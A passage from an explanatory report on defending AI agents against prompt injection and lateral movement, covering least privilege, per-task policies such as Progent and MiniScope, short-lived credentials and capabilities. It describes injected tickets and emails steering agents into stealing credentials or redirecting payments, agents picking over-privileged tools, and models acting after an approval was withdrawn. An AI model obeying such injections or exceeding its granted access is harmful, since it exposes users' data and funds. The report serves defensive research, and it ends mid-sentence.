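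In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) corrupted messages between agents in eight network layouts, using five open-weight models. On average, the top 20% of links accounted for more than half of the successful attacks. Their method ranks links before any attack, using each link's position in the graph and test runs that show how much the work depends on it. In a customer-service system, monitoring the top-ranked tenth of links covered 33.9% of successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for links chosen at random.

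An attack in these experiments succeeded if the team produced a wrong result, so the ranking doesn't measure how much access an attacker would gain. It also ranks links by the damage they could do if corrupted, not by whether an outsider can get text onto them. An owner could use the reachability test to find the links that outsiders' text can reach, then use this ranking to choose which of those to monitor first.

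## How much does least privilege limit the spread?

If outsiders' text can reach an agent, its owner can limit the damage by giving the agent less access. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The paper also recommended that a system refuse any access that hasn't been expressly permitted, so that "the default situation is lack of access".

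Least privilege shrinks F(a), the set of functions an agent can call, and so reduces how far any injection that gets to the agent can spread.

Few organisations come close to least privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows over-privileged. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* points out that coding agents start from the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's default. Once installed, they inherit the user's files, credentials and network access, and they then read text from untrusted sources.

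### One repository token, restricted in three ways

An owner can restrict an agent at three levels of detail. A role sets what the agent may do across all its tasks. A separate set of tools for each task leaves out the tools that task doesn't need. The owner can also limit arguments, the inputs to a tool call, to control, for example, which repository the agent reads or which address it writes to.

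Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub's MCP server with a classic personal access token. The token gives the assistant access to every repository the user can access, through roughly 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes. The user asks for a summary of one repository's open issues, which requires only two of those tools, both read-only, and access to no other repository. The user's next task is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

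The table extends their example to a case where the agent's role covers both tasks in all of the user's repositories and an injection succeeds during one of the tasks.

| Restriction | What an injection could do during the issue summary | What it could do during the build fix |
|---|---|---|
| Role only | Publish private code, or change code in any repository | The same |
| Role, and only the tools the task needs | Read issues in private repositories and add them to the summary | Change code in any repository, or copy private code into a public one |
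| Role, tools, and arguments limited to one repository | Distort the summary | Put harmful code into that repository |

The tightest restriction leaves an attacker with almost nothing in the issue summary task, but in the build fix the attacker can still change the repository's code, because the agent needs that access to do the task. The owner could also bar the agent from editing the pipeline's own job files. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends this kind of limit, so that permission to fix a failing test does not include write access to the pipeline. Harmful code in an ordinary source file would still run when the pipeline tested it, so someone has to review the change itself to catch it.

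Ordinary tokens cannot express the tightest limits. A GitHub token can be restricted to one repository, but an OAuth scope generally covers a kind of operation, such as sending payments, rather than one particular payment. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that finer scopes would not solve this, because the right values for an operation's arguments often come from the task or from another service. The server therefore receives a valid token and cannot distinguish the intended payment from any other that the scope permits, so something between the agent and the server has to check the arguments.

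Surapani and colleagues also apply least privilege to how much of a tool's output goes back to the model and how much access an agent passes to a sub-agent. Both matter for lateral movement because a tool's output may contain credentials, and a sub-agent that has only the access its subtask needs is less useful to an attacker.

### Why the right permissions are hard to know in advance

A phone app's developer knows what the app does and can request matching permissions, and an outsider can inspect the code to see whether the app needs them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that this doesn't work for agents because an agent has no fixed program to inspect, only a request in ordinary language that may change from one minute to the next.

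In one example, a user asks a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service similar to GitHub, saying that some work is finished. The agent should only be able to open that issue and write in its comment box. Nobody could have written this policy before the user made the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, but by now its context may contain text from strangers. Erasing the context before working out the new permissions would be safe, but the agent would forget what it had been doing.

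Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials covering every task its role might involve. The agent won't necessarily limit itself to the tools with the least privilege each task needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which 6 chose a tool with more privilege than necessary over 30% of the time.

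Finding a place to enforce a limit can also be hard. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks does little to distinguish reading an issue from deleting one. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that applies its rules to the browser's web requests, where that difference is visible. A coding agent's shell poses a similar problem, since a single tool can run almost any command.

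Excess privilege is also only part of the problem. Christodorescu and colleagues examined 11 attacks on agent products and judged that least privilege was violated in at least four. Failures to control where information could flow were more common.

### Progent: a policy for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes a policy for each task and revises it as the agent works. This account follows the paper's May 2026 update.

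A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool and can set conditions on the arguments, such as a fixed recipient or a pattern that a file name must match. Ordinary code compares every tool call with the rules before the call runs. Forbidding rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent then gets an error message and can try to finish the task another way.

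A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of available tools. It has not yet read anything from outside, so a planted email or web page cannot influence this policy. An organisation can add permanent rules that the model's policy cannot override.

The first policy is often too narrow, because the agent discovers what the task involves only as it goes along. After a tool call, Progent asks the model whether that kind of call could justify changing the policy, without showing it the result. If the answer is yes, the model sees the result and proposes a new policy. An SMT solver, a program that can check whether a logical statement holds for every possible value, then tests whether

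A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

where A(P) is the set of all tool calls that the current policy allows and A(P′) is the set that the proposed one would allow. If the condition holds, the new policy takes effect automatically. If the new policy would allow even one additional call, it counts as an expansion and needs approval, however many other permissions it removes.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email.

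| Point in the task | Proposed policy | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | Allow only a search for that email | Takes effect before the agent reads anything |
| The list asks for a summary of recent email, posted to the user's Slack | Also allow reading recent email, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages | Expansion; needs approval |
| The agent finds the user's Slack name | Allow Slack messages only to that name | Narrowing; takes effect automatically |
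| One of the recent emails contains an injection | Perhaps also allow sending email to an outsider | Expansion; the approver can refuse |

The approver can be a person, a setting that accepts or refuses every expansion of the agent's permissions, or a set of rules for particular tools. The solver guarantees that permissions never grow without approval, but it cannot distinguish good expansions from bad ones. In the example, the genuine to-do list and the injection both reach the agent by email and lead to requests for more access.

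### What Progent's results measure

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks, using OpenAI's gpt-4o both as the agent and to write the policies. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, which has ten kinds of agent. The paper says the share of ordinary tasks completed was maintained on both benchmarks, but it shows those results in a chart without listing the figures.

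In these tests the approver accepted every expansion, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's guarantee contributed nothing to the headline figures. They measure how well gpt-4o wrote policies. Most of the benefit came from the first policy, since attack success on AgentDojo was already down to 2.5% with updates turned off. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, attack success fell to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the person had fairly little to review.

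However, Shi and colleagues assumed an unusually careful reviewer, who would never grant unrestricted use of a payment tool and would reject a malicious recipient. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but people who nearly always approve may not notice a harmful prompt.

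The strength of the first policy also depends on the task. Shi and colleagues attribute its success to the clearly stated goals in many of the benchmark's requests. The online shop's operations agent might be told only to resolve a stranger's ticket, and the ticket would then determine which servers and tools the agent needed. The first policy could allow little beyond reading the ticket, and almost everything would depend on the approvals that followed.

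Progent also helps newer models, though they need it less. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attack success was 6.8% without Progent and 0.5% with it. Three attacks that Shi and colleagues aimed at the policy updates raised the success rate only slightly. In a team of one coordinator and six specialist agents, a single policy covering the whole team stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had previously succeeded. A shared policy makes sense when all the agents work for the same user, but it doesn't limit what one agent can request from another. CapScope, the design in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), instead derives a separate grant for each sub-agent.

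On ASB, most of the attacks that got through used tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate tools. Handwritten rules reduced attack success to zero, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes when writing such policies.

Progent also doesn't address attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as steering an agent towards one of several valid hotels. Shi and colleagues left two tasks of this kind out of their AgentDojo test. The build fix is a more serious example for lateral movement, because an agent that must be able to change code can also add harmful code. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* notes that nobody has tested how well runtime policy checks work in software repositories, where ordinary documentation often contains real commands.

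### MiniScope: the smallest set of scopes

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, avoid having a language model choose permissions. Their system starts from the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail and Slack already publish. The agent submits a plan of the tool calls it wants to make, and MiniScope selects scopes so as to

minimise the sum of cost(s) over the selected scopes s, with every planned call covered by at least one of them.

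MiniScope measures how broad a scope is by counting the operations it allows. It has to calculate which scopes to request because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 operations can each be authorised by more than one scope. MiniScope then shows the user any scopes the agent doesn't already have, and the user can allow them once, for the session or permanently. MiniScope keeps the real credentials and checks each call before forwarding it.

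When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the scopes instead, the best commercial models matched the calculated minimum 70% to 83% of the time. The researchers also applied the calculation to real products and found six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when scopes covering 32 would have been enough. The extra access let it change and delete email, although it was advertised as only reading email. MiniScope increased task time by 1% to 6%.

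None of these results measures how often attacks succeed. MiniScope relies on the user to notice an odd request. If an injected email leads the agent to plan a deletion, the user sees a request for full access to Gmail and can refuse it. But Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't prevent misuse within a scope the user has already granted. Slack's standard permission to send messages lets an agent write to anyone in the workspace, so an injection could make the agent send private information to the wrong colleague without triggering a new permission request.

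Defining the "minimum" set of scopes by counting operations gives deleting a calendar the same weight as reading one, although an owner can assign different weights. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best solution is unique. Two sets of scopes might each be sufficient without either containing the other, and the choice between them would then depend on the weights.

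### SEAgent: rules about where information has been

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* proposed a framework called SEAgent in January 2026. SEAgent uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy applies to every program and no program can waive it, so it doesn't predict what a task needs. The owner labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and whether its output is private or comes from an untrusted source. Agents and databases get labels too.

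SEAgent builds a graph of how information moves between agents as they work, and its rules forbid certain paths through that graph. One rule blocks any path from an untrusted outside source to a tool that writes or executes and has moderate or high sensitivity. Another stops an unverified agent from reaching a sensitive tool through any number of other agents. The second rule protects the smart lock. Limiting each agent's own tools would not have protected it, because the search agent never had access to the lock.

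The table compares the published results of the three systems.

| System and setting | Attack success | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo, gpt-4o | 39.9% without, 1.0% with | Described as maintained |
| Progent, ASB, gpt-4o | 70.3% without, 3.9% with | Described as comparable |
| MiniScope, generated requests for ten real applications | Not measured | 1–6% longer |
| SEAgent, AgentDojo | 39.14% without, 0% with | Measured on another benchmark |
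| SEAgent, API-Bank | Not measured | 72.97% of tool calls correct without, 68.29% with |

SEAgent's record of zero successful attacks is impressive, but it is unclear how much usefulness it loses in exchange, because the researchers measured attacks and usefulness on different tasks. The average loss on API-Bank was small, but on tasks that needed two tools, the share of correct calls dropped from 74% to 50%. In a second version of the test, which put each conversation into a single request, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks. In both, the agent had used Wikipedia, which was labeled "untrusted", before trying to record health data or book an appointment.

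The shop's operations agent would constantly run into that kind of block. Its tickets come from outsiders, and restarting a server is a sensitive action, so SEAgent's rule would stop the agent from doing its job. The owner could write an exception for tickets, but that would reopen the path the rule was meant to close. For teams of agents, the researchers showed the defence working only in a case study. Their larger test of teams ran without labels or rules, so it doesn't measure how much legitimate cooperation the rules would prevent.

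SEAgent also departs from Saltzer and Schroeder's default by allowing any action that matches no rule, whereas Progent refuses it. If an owner forgets to label a tool or write a rule for it, SEAgent may let an attack through, while Progent would more likely interrupt legitimate work.

### Frameworks that check the tool but not the call

Popular agent frameworks provide little of this protection unless developers add it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a June audit of what happens between a model's output and the resulting action in the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the party behind a request is entitled to make that particular call with those particular values.

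Mellafe Zuvic calls the choice of tools "capability gating", which is unrelated to Hardy's capabilities. In LangChain, the framework looks up the tool the model named, usually checks that the inputs have the right form, and runs the tool. An attacker's bank account number would pass that check. Stripe's toolkit can limit the agent to certain actions, and the Stripe key has its own limits, but within those limits the toolkit passes on the amount and customer the model supplied.

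Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain carried it out on a mock payment system. ScopeGate, a checker that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, blocked the same call before it reached the payment system. ScopeGate compares account numbers with a list the operator has approved, caps payments and rejects calls to unrecognised tools. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that was given the reasons its earlier attempts had failed.

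This work is by one independent researcher, who tested no live service and does not call the gap a software flaw. The frameworks' developers could fairly reply that only the application has the information about which accounts a customer may use. LangChain and LlamaIndex also let developers add a human approval step. But a developer who has carefully chosen an agent's tools may think that is enough protection, when a confused deputy needs only one legitimate tool. The gap also matters more with cheaper models. In a related test of 27 models, the 12 low-cost ones attempted the unauthorised action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models.

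Progent lets a model write policies, but Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of a policy should come from a model, even indirectly, because an injection that corrupts a tool call could also corrupt the policy meant to limit it. This objection largely doesn't apply to Progent's first policy, which the model writes before reading any outside text, but it does apply to later expansions of that policy unless a careful person reviews them. However, ScopeGate's approved lists work better for a merchant with a few known bank accounts than for an agent whose recipients change with every task.

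ScopeGate's published procedure also doesn't check who made the request. If two customers' accounts are on the operator's list, a message from one customer could redirect a payment to the other's account. Preventing that requires a separate list for each customer, or a payment service that checks the customer's own rights.

### Microsoft's advice on roles

Microsoft's July 2026 guidance on least privilege for agents relies mainly on tools companies already have. Microsoft advises giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a written purpose, instead of a credential shared with other agents. If agents share a credential, the logs can't show which one acted, and revoking the credential stops them all.

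Microsoft recommends building roles around small tasks, such as drafting a ticket, rather than around teams or departments. It says reading and writing should have separate roles or tools, and deletions, exports and permission changes should need further approval. The owner should also limit the agent to an approved list of tools. When a task needs more access, the agent should get it temporarily and then return to its minimal role. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* gives similar advice for Amazon's cloud.

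Under this scheme, the shop might give its operations agent one role for reading server logs and another for restarting the checkout server. An injection that arrived while the agent was reading logs could not make it restart anything. The shop would have to define these roles and keep them current, and Microsoft expects companies to fail at this. In its example, a team gives an agent a broad reading role because that is quick. Later the team adds a broad writing role so the agent can fix the problems it finds, and never revisits the design.

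The guidance also addresses the gap Mellafe Zuvic found. Microsoft says every service an agent calls should check the role and scope again instead of trusting the program that sent the request. It says logs should record the role the agent used and the person it was acting for, so that investigators can tell who authorised an action. It also warns against relying on a prompt to restrict what the agent does, because an injection can override the prompt.

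Microsoft sells identity and security products and gives no figures on how much its advice reduces attacks. The individual measures are sensible, but separate roles help only if the agent doesn't hold them all at once. Microsoft advises owners to analyse an agent's combined permissions, because several reasonable roles can together give it dangerous access. If the shop leaves both of its agent's roles active all day, an injection in the logs can still make the agent restart the server.

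## What does just-in-time access add?

Just-in-time access keeps the online shop's operations agent from holding all its roles at once. The agent gets access for one task or a short period, after which the access expires. Suppose a ticket reports a slow checkout page, and the agent starts with no rights on any server. The sequence would then be:

1. The agent proves its identity to an issuing service.
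2. It requests access for a task, such as reading the checkout server's logs.
3. A policy decides, or a person does if the request is risky.
4. The service issues a credential that covers only that server and that purpose.
5. The credential expires after, say, ten minutes. To restart the server, the agent has to make a new request.

In the first step, an agent has to prove its identity before it has a credential. Surapani and colleagues solve this by separating identity from authority. A bootstrap identity shows only which program is calling, and the issuing service grants authority to act after checking the user, the policy and the requested call.

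*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, describes how the bootstrap can work. The issuing system checks evidence about the program and its machine, such as where the company deployed the program and whether anyone has altered the software. It then issues a short-lived identity credential and renews it automatically. The draft forbids giving the language model access to any credential.

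The second step, turning a task written in ordinary language into a list of permissions, is harder, and Kasselman and colleagues do not cover it in their draft. Setting a time limit is easy by comparison, so just-in-time access has the same main difficulty as least privilege.

### SSH certificates, cloud roles and publishing tokens

SSH certificates replace each server's list of accepted keys with trust in one signing authority. The authority signs the public half of the agent's key together with an expiry time and the accounts the agent may log in to. It can also restrict the certificate to one command or one network address. Because the certificate expires, nobody has to remove an old key from forty web servers. But a server normally checks the certificate only at login. If a certificate lasts ten minutes, a session that the agent opens in the ninth minute can continue after the certificate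 expires, unless the server also limits how long sessions last.

A temporary cloud role involves a similar exchange. The agent proves its identity to the provider's token service, which checks whether the role's owner lets that identity use the role and returns a temporary key. On AWS, the key lasts an hour by default. The caller can ask for as little as 15 minutes, and the owner can allow up to 12 hours. The caller can also ask for fewer permissions than the role has:

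usable access = P(role) ∩ P(session),

where P(role) is everything the role allows and P(session) is the narrower set requested for this session. A request can therefore reduce the role's access but never add to it.

Short-lived tokens alone don't make access just-in-time. A program on a cloud machine with an attached identity can always get a new token when the old one expires. That is still standing access, because no step checks whether a task needs the access.

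The third setting is a build pipeline that publishes software. Identity federation lets one system accept another's proof of identity, commonly through the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard. When a release job runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement of which repository and workflow it belongs to. The package registry verifies the signature, checks that the repository and workflow match those the package's owner has registered, and issues a publishing token for that run. Cline now publishes to npm only this way, and each version carries a signed record of the source commit and pipeline run that produced it.

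Federation does not stop an intruder who controls a job that the registry trusts, so Cline still needed its change to the build cache.

### Token exchange when an agent acts for a user

Many agents act for a particular person, and the services they call must identify both the person and the agent. In OAuth, the user signs in to an authorization server and approves the access, so the agent never handles the user's password. The server then gives the agent a token with the user's identifier in one field and the agent's in another.

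Suppose Dana, who works in the shop's support team, asks an agent about an order. The agent calls an order tool with a token that represents Dana, and the tool has to query the payments service. If the tool forwarded the token, anyone who found it in the payments service's logs could use it to call the order tool as Dana. In a token exchange, the tool instead presents the token to the authorization server and receives a new one that works only at the payments service, still identifies Dana, and can carry fewer rights. Kasselman and colleagues advise that tools should never forward tokens, because doing so makes theft and lateral attacks more likely.

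They also recommend transaction tokens inside services made up of many smaller programs. Each token is tied to the details of one operation, such as the amount of a refund, so an attacker who finds it cannot use it for a different amount.

Token exchange would have helped in Surapani and colleagues' invoice example, where an agent with only read permission from the user passed a payment request to a finance agent. If the finance agent had needed to exchange the user's read-only token for one that allowed payments, the authorization server could have refused. Token exchange would not have helped in Costello's ServiceNow test, because the token would have correctly identified the administrator and the ticket agent but has no field for the person who wrote the ticket.

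### How much an attacker can do in an hour

Somebody used Cline's exposed npm token eight days after the company tried to replace it. The token still worked because the maintainers had deleted the wrong one. A one-hour token would have expired about a week earlier despite that mistake. If the intruder took the token when the nightly jobs were failing, between 31 January and 3 February, they held it for at least 13 days.

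Mitiga's case suggests the opposite. The manipulated coding agent took 111 seconds to get from the developer's question to the theft, so 32 such sequences would fit into a one-hour credential lifetime (3,600 ÷ 111 ≈ 32). The table repeats the calculation for other lifetimes. Its last column assumes that the agent reads the credential at a random moment in the credential's lifetime and, as in Mitiga's case, takes 82 seconds to send it to the attacker.

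| Credential's lifetime | Complete 111-second chains that fit | Average time left for the thief |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2 | 1.3 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 8 | 6 minutes |
| 1 hour | 32 | 29 minutes |
| 12 hours | 389 | 6 hours |
| No expiry | No limit | Until someone revokes it |

Shortening a credential's lifetime from 12 hours to 15 minutes helps a great deal against a thief who waits hours to use it, but makes little difference against an attacker whose software uses it immediately. Expiry also doesn't stop a manipulated agent from acting within a live session, where even a five-minute credential lasts long enough to complete the whole attack chain.

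Automatic renewal weakens expiry further. If the program running the agent fetches a new credential whenever the old one expires, someone who stole the old credential loses access, but the manipulated agent keeps its access for as long as it runs.

Just-in-time access also protects less against injection than the role's short active time suggests. If the shop's agent needs the restart role for 20 minutes a day, the role is inactive 98.6% of the time, so an attacker who breaks into the agent's machine at a random moment will probably find no active role. But an injection reaches the agent while it is working on the planted ticket, when it is most likely to have the role or be about to request it.

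Any keys or users that an attacker creates during a session remain after it expires, so a temporary role should not include permission to create other credentials.

### When the manipulated agent makes the request

An agent that has read an injection can request more access itself, giving a plausible reason taken from the planted text. The service that issues access will receive a well-formed request from a genuine agent.

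*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested a way to make this decision without relying on the agent. A small language model trained for the purpose read each task's description and predicted which of 15 permissions the task required. Compared with giving an agent every permission, limits based on the employee's department removed 27.9% of the exposed access, with each permission weighted by its risk. Adding the model's predictions raised this to 84.4%.

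Those figures measure how much access the system removes, not how many attacks fail, and they include permissions it wrongly withheld. At the recommended setting, 21 of the 100 test tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. Noyan had set the limit beforehand at below 10% for a system ready for deployment.

The classifier also has the weakness it was meant to remove, because an attacker may be able to influence the task description. Noyan acknowledges this, and writes that the classifier "will faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description". A last layer of fixed rules forbids certain combinations of permissions regardless of the description. When the classifier was bypassed, these rules removed only 11.5% to 13.6% of the access in three departments, and they blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

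The shop's agent takes its task description from the stranger's ticket. The shop could instead have an employee or a fixed form choose the category of fault, and give each category a fixed set of permissions. Text in a ticket about a slow page could not then lead the agent to request access to the customer database, although a fault that fits no category would have to wait for a person.

### Approval by habit

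Sending every request to a person creates another problem, because an agent that asks too often teaches its user to accept requests out of habit, even with no attacker involved. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares this to a known attack on logins, in which intruders send repeated approval requests to a victim's phone until the victim accepts. As a possible remedy, NIST mentions having the user approve a plan for the whole task in advance, which reduces the number of prompts.

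Kasselman and colleagues address a different weakness: the program showing the prompt may itself be under the attacker's influence. Under their draft, the authorization server contacts the user separately, for instance through an app on their phone, and issues the access itself. A click in the agent's own window is not enough. This prevents an agent from faking the user's consent, but it doesn't stop users from approving requests out of habit. According to the draft, the existing protocol for such requests is also a poor fit when approval is needed in the middle of a task.

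Even a careful approval can end up authorizing an action the approver didn't intend. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the agent then executed. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed, for example because someone had rewritten the approved script. An approval is therefore safer if it covers one exact action and the service that carries out the action checks that it matches the approval.

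### The issuing service as a target

Just-in-time access replaces many scattered secrets with a service that can create new ones. An attacker who controls an SSH signing authority can sign a certificate for any account on any server that trusts that authority. Short certificate lifetimes don't help, because the attacker can sign another certificate when the first expires. A company can reduce this risk by keeping the signing key in dedicated hardware, running separate authorities for testing and production, and requiring two people to approve any change to the issuing policy.

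The service also has to stay available. If it fails, agents can't get new credentials, and the shop needs its operations agent most when systems are failing. Companies commonly keep an emergency credential for this case, but that credential is standing access, so it should be stored where the agent can't read it.

### Binding a credential to a machine or process

Most credentials in the published incidents were bearer credentials, which work for anyone who presents them. The alternative is to bind a token to a private key that stays on one machine. NIST recommends a standard for this, Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), in which the caller signs a proof with the private key for each request. Someone who copies only the token cannot produce that proof.

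Dedicated hardware can go further by never releasing the private key to any program. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes this for AI agents. In its design, a person also signs a mandate that limits what the agent may do, and individual actions are approved on another device. The proposed design is meant to work on top of OAuth, MCP and existing cloud identities, so that companies could adopt it in stages.

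With a key of this kind on the developer's laptop, the attacker in Mitiga's case would have received a credential that worked only on that laptop. They would have had to keep steering the agent, and every call would have come from a machine the company controls. This is a real improvement, because defenders could then end the attack by disconnecting that machine. But the manipulated agent could still have used the access. Binding the key to a single process stops other programs on the laptop from using it. It doesn't stop a manipulated agent, because the agent is the process that is supposed to use the key.

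### Revoking access before it expires

How fast a company can cut off an agent depends on how its services check tokens. Many tokens contain everything a service needs, so the service verifies the signature without contacting the issuer. This is quick, but the service isn't notified when the issuer cancels a token and may accept it until it expires. Other services check each token with the issuer, which makes revocation faster but means they depend on the issuer being available. Kasselman and colleagues treat short token lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation. They also describe a system that notifies services of a revoked session or a raised risk, and they require any service that receives a notice to stop using its stored decisions without undue delay.

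AWS offers no way to cancel a single temporary key. The owner can block every session that the role issued before a chosen time, but this stops legitimate work under the same role as well as the attacker. Giving each agent its own role keeps that disruption small.

Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks, with the authorization rule stated in the prompt, and measured what they did when someone withdrew an approval mid-task. When a notice of the change arrived in time, the GPT, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorized actions, while Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. Without a notice, all five models mostly went ahead, even when they had a tool that would have shown them the change.

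In a second set of tests, coding agents fixed a bug and then published the result. A service that checked only whether the files had changed accepted all 12 attempts to publish to production after approval had been withdrawn, while a service that checked the approval at publication accepted none. In 11 of the 12 refused cases, the agent published instead to a test environment that its instructions allowed as a fallback, so a refusal didn't have to end the task. The study's checking program added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. These tests involved withdrawn approvals, not injections, but a check in the receiving service doesn't depend on why the agent makes the call.

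Microsoft advises companies to practise disabling an agent, replacing its credentials and undoing its actions before an emergency. A rehearsal might have shown Cline that npm's management page did not list every token, and Binance had to work out its revocation procedures while the thieves were moving money.

### Telling the agent's actions from the user's

When an agent runs under the user's own account, responders investigating an attack often can't tell which actions the user took and which the agent took. NIST warns that this arrangement, common for agents on developers' machines, lets the agent impersonate the user. NIST and Microsoft both recommend giving each agent a separate identity, linked to the person or system that operates it. *AI Identity* (2026) describes credentials that bind an agent to its human or organisational owner, so that an investigator can trace each action to someone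 responsible.

Temporary credentials help responders trace an agent's actions because the service that issues them records each one. An SSH certificate can carry an identifier that the server logs at login, and a cloud session can carry a name. If the organization uses the ticket number for both, a responder can collect everything the agent did for one ticket across the servers and the cloud account. Microsoft cautions against creating a new identity for each task and suggests giving the agent a stable identity with temporary rights added to it.

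Kasselman and colleagues set a minimum for what the logs must contain:

- the agent's identity, and the user or system it was acting for
- the resource, the requested action and the decision
- the time, and a number that links related requests
- any risk information that influenced the decision
- any later revocation, and its cause

These fields distinguish Dana's own actions from those of an agent working for Dana. To tell whether the agent was doing what Dana wanted or following an injection, the company also has to record which texts the agent had read before each call.

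### Standards work and missing measurements

NIST is still deciding what to recommend for agents. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked companies and researchers how to define least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and which controls limit the damage after a successful injection. The planned project covers agents inside an organisation and leaves outside agents for later. Galluzzo's August post, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), reports over 600 formal responses. NIST followed it in October with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

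Guidance on tokens in general is further along. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines cover how US agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. An IETF working group on the identity of programs has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. The draft mostly combines existing standards, so companies can already use many of its parts.

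No controlled study seems to have compared the same attacks on agents with standing access and agents with expiring access. Noyan's study varied which permissions an agent received, not how long they lasted, and Santos-Grueiro's examined withdrawn approvals. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (2026) tested expiry, and every session ended when it should have, but the test had only five trials per condition and did not measure harm. The evidence for short credential lifetimes therefore comes from the timing of incidents like Cline's. A direct test would run the same injections against agents with different credential lifetimes and count the systems the attacker reached during the session separately from those reached afterwards.

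## What changes when an agent's access is held as capabilities?

A credential that lasts ten minutes is still ambient authority for those ten minutes. It works for any server that the online shop's operations agent names, even if the name came from a ticket an attacker planted. Hardy's capability prevents this by combining the reference to a server and the right to use it in a single object.

### Joining the name and the right

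*Authority Is Not a String* traces the idea to Dennis and Van Horn (1966), who combined the name of a resource with the authority to use it. In most systems, a program supplies only a name, such as a file path, and the system looks up what the program's identity may do with that file. Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing records because a user supplied the file's name and the operators had given the compiler permission to write to it.

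In a capability system, a user without access to the billing file has no capability for it, and so can't pass one to the compiler. The compiler would use its own capability for the usage statistics, and would have no reason to use that capability for the user's output. Alhindi notes that a program in such a system gets access only from the capabilities it has, not from its identity.

*Authority Is Not a String* summarises a distinction that Miller and Shapiro (2003) drew between permission and authority. A program's permissions cover what it can do directly, while its authority also includes what it can bring about through other programs. The shop's triage agent, for example, has no permission on any server, but it has some authority over the servers because the maintenance agent acts on its requests.

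Miller and Shapiro also showed how attenuation follows from the ordinary passing of references. A program with a capability to read and write a whole folder can make a new one that only reads a single file, and give that to another program. The recipient cannot widen it, because it never receives the original. A capability c′ is no wider than c if

every action that c′ allows is also an action that c allows.

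If every handover obeys this rule, access can't grow as work passes from one agent to the next.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recounts how engineers have built capabilities into operating systems, processors and programming languages. Few of these systems became popular. Alhindi attributes this partly to usability, since developers who understood capabilities in principle had trouble using them in code.

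A language model outputs only text, and an attacker who can steer it can make it output any text, including any secret string in its context, so such a string would be a poor capability. A program outside the model has to hold the capabilities and decide which ones a given output can use. The designs below put that program in the software that runs the agent's loop, the operating system's kernel, an interpreter or a compiler.

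### How CapScope creates, narrows and checks access

CapScope, the design in *Authority Is Not a String*, works in the harness, which is the program that runs a coding agent's loop. The harness keeps a separate store of capabilities for each agent, outside the model's context. Each capability is a pair

Cap[e, φ],

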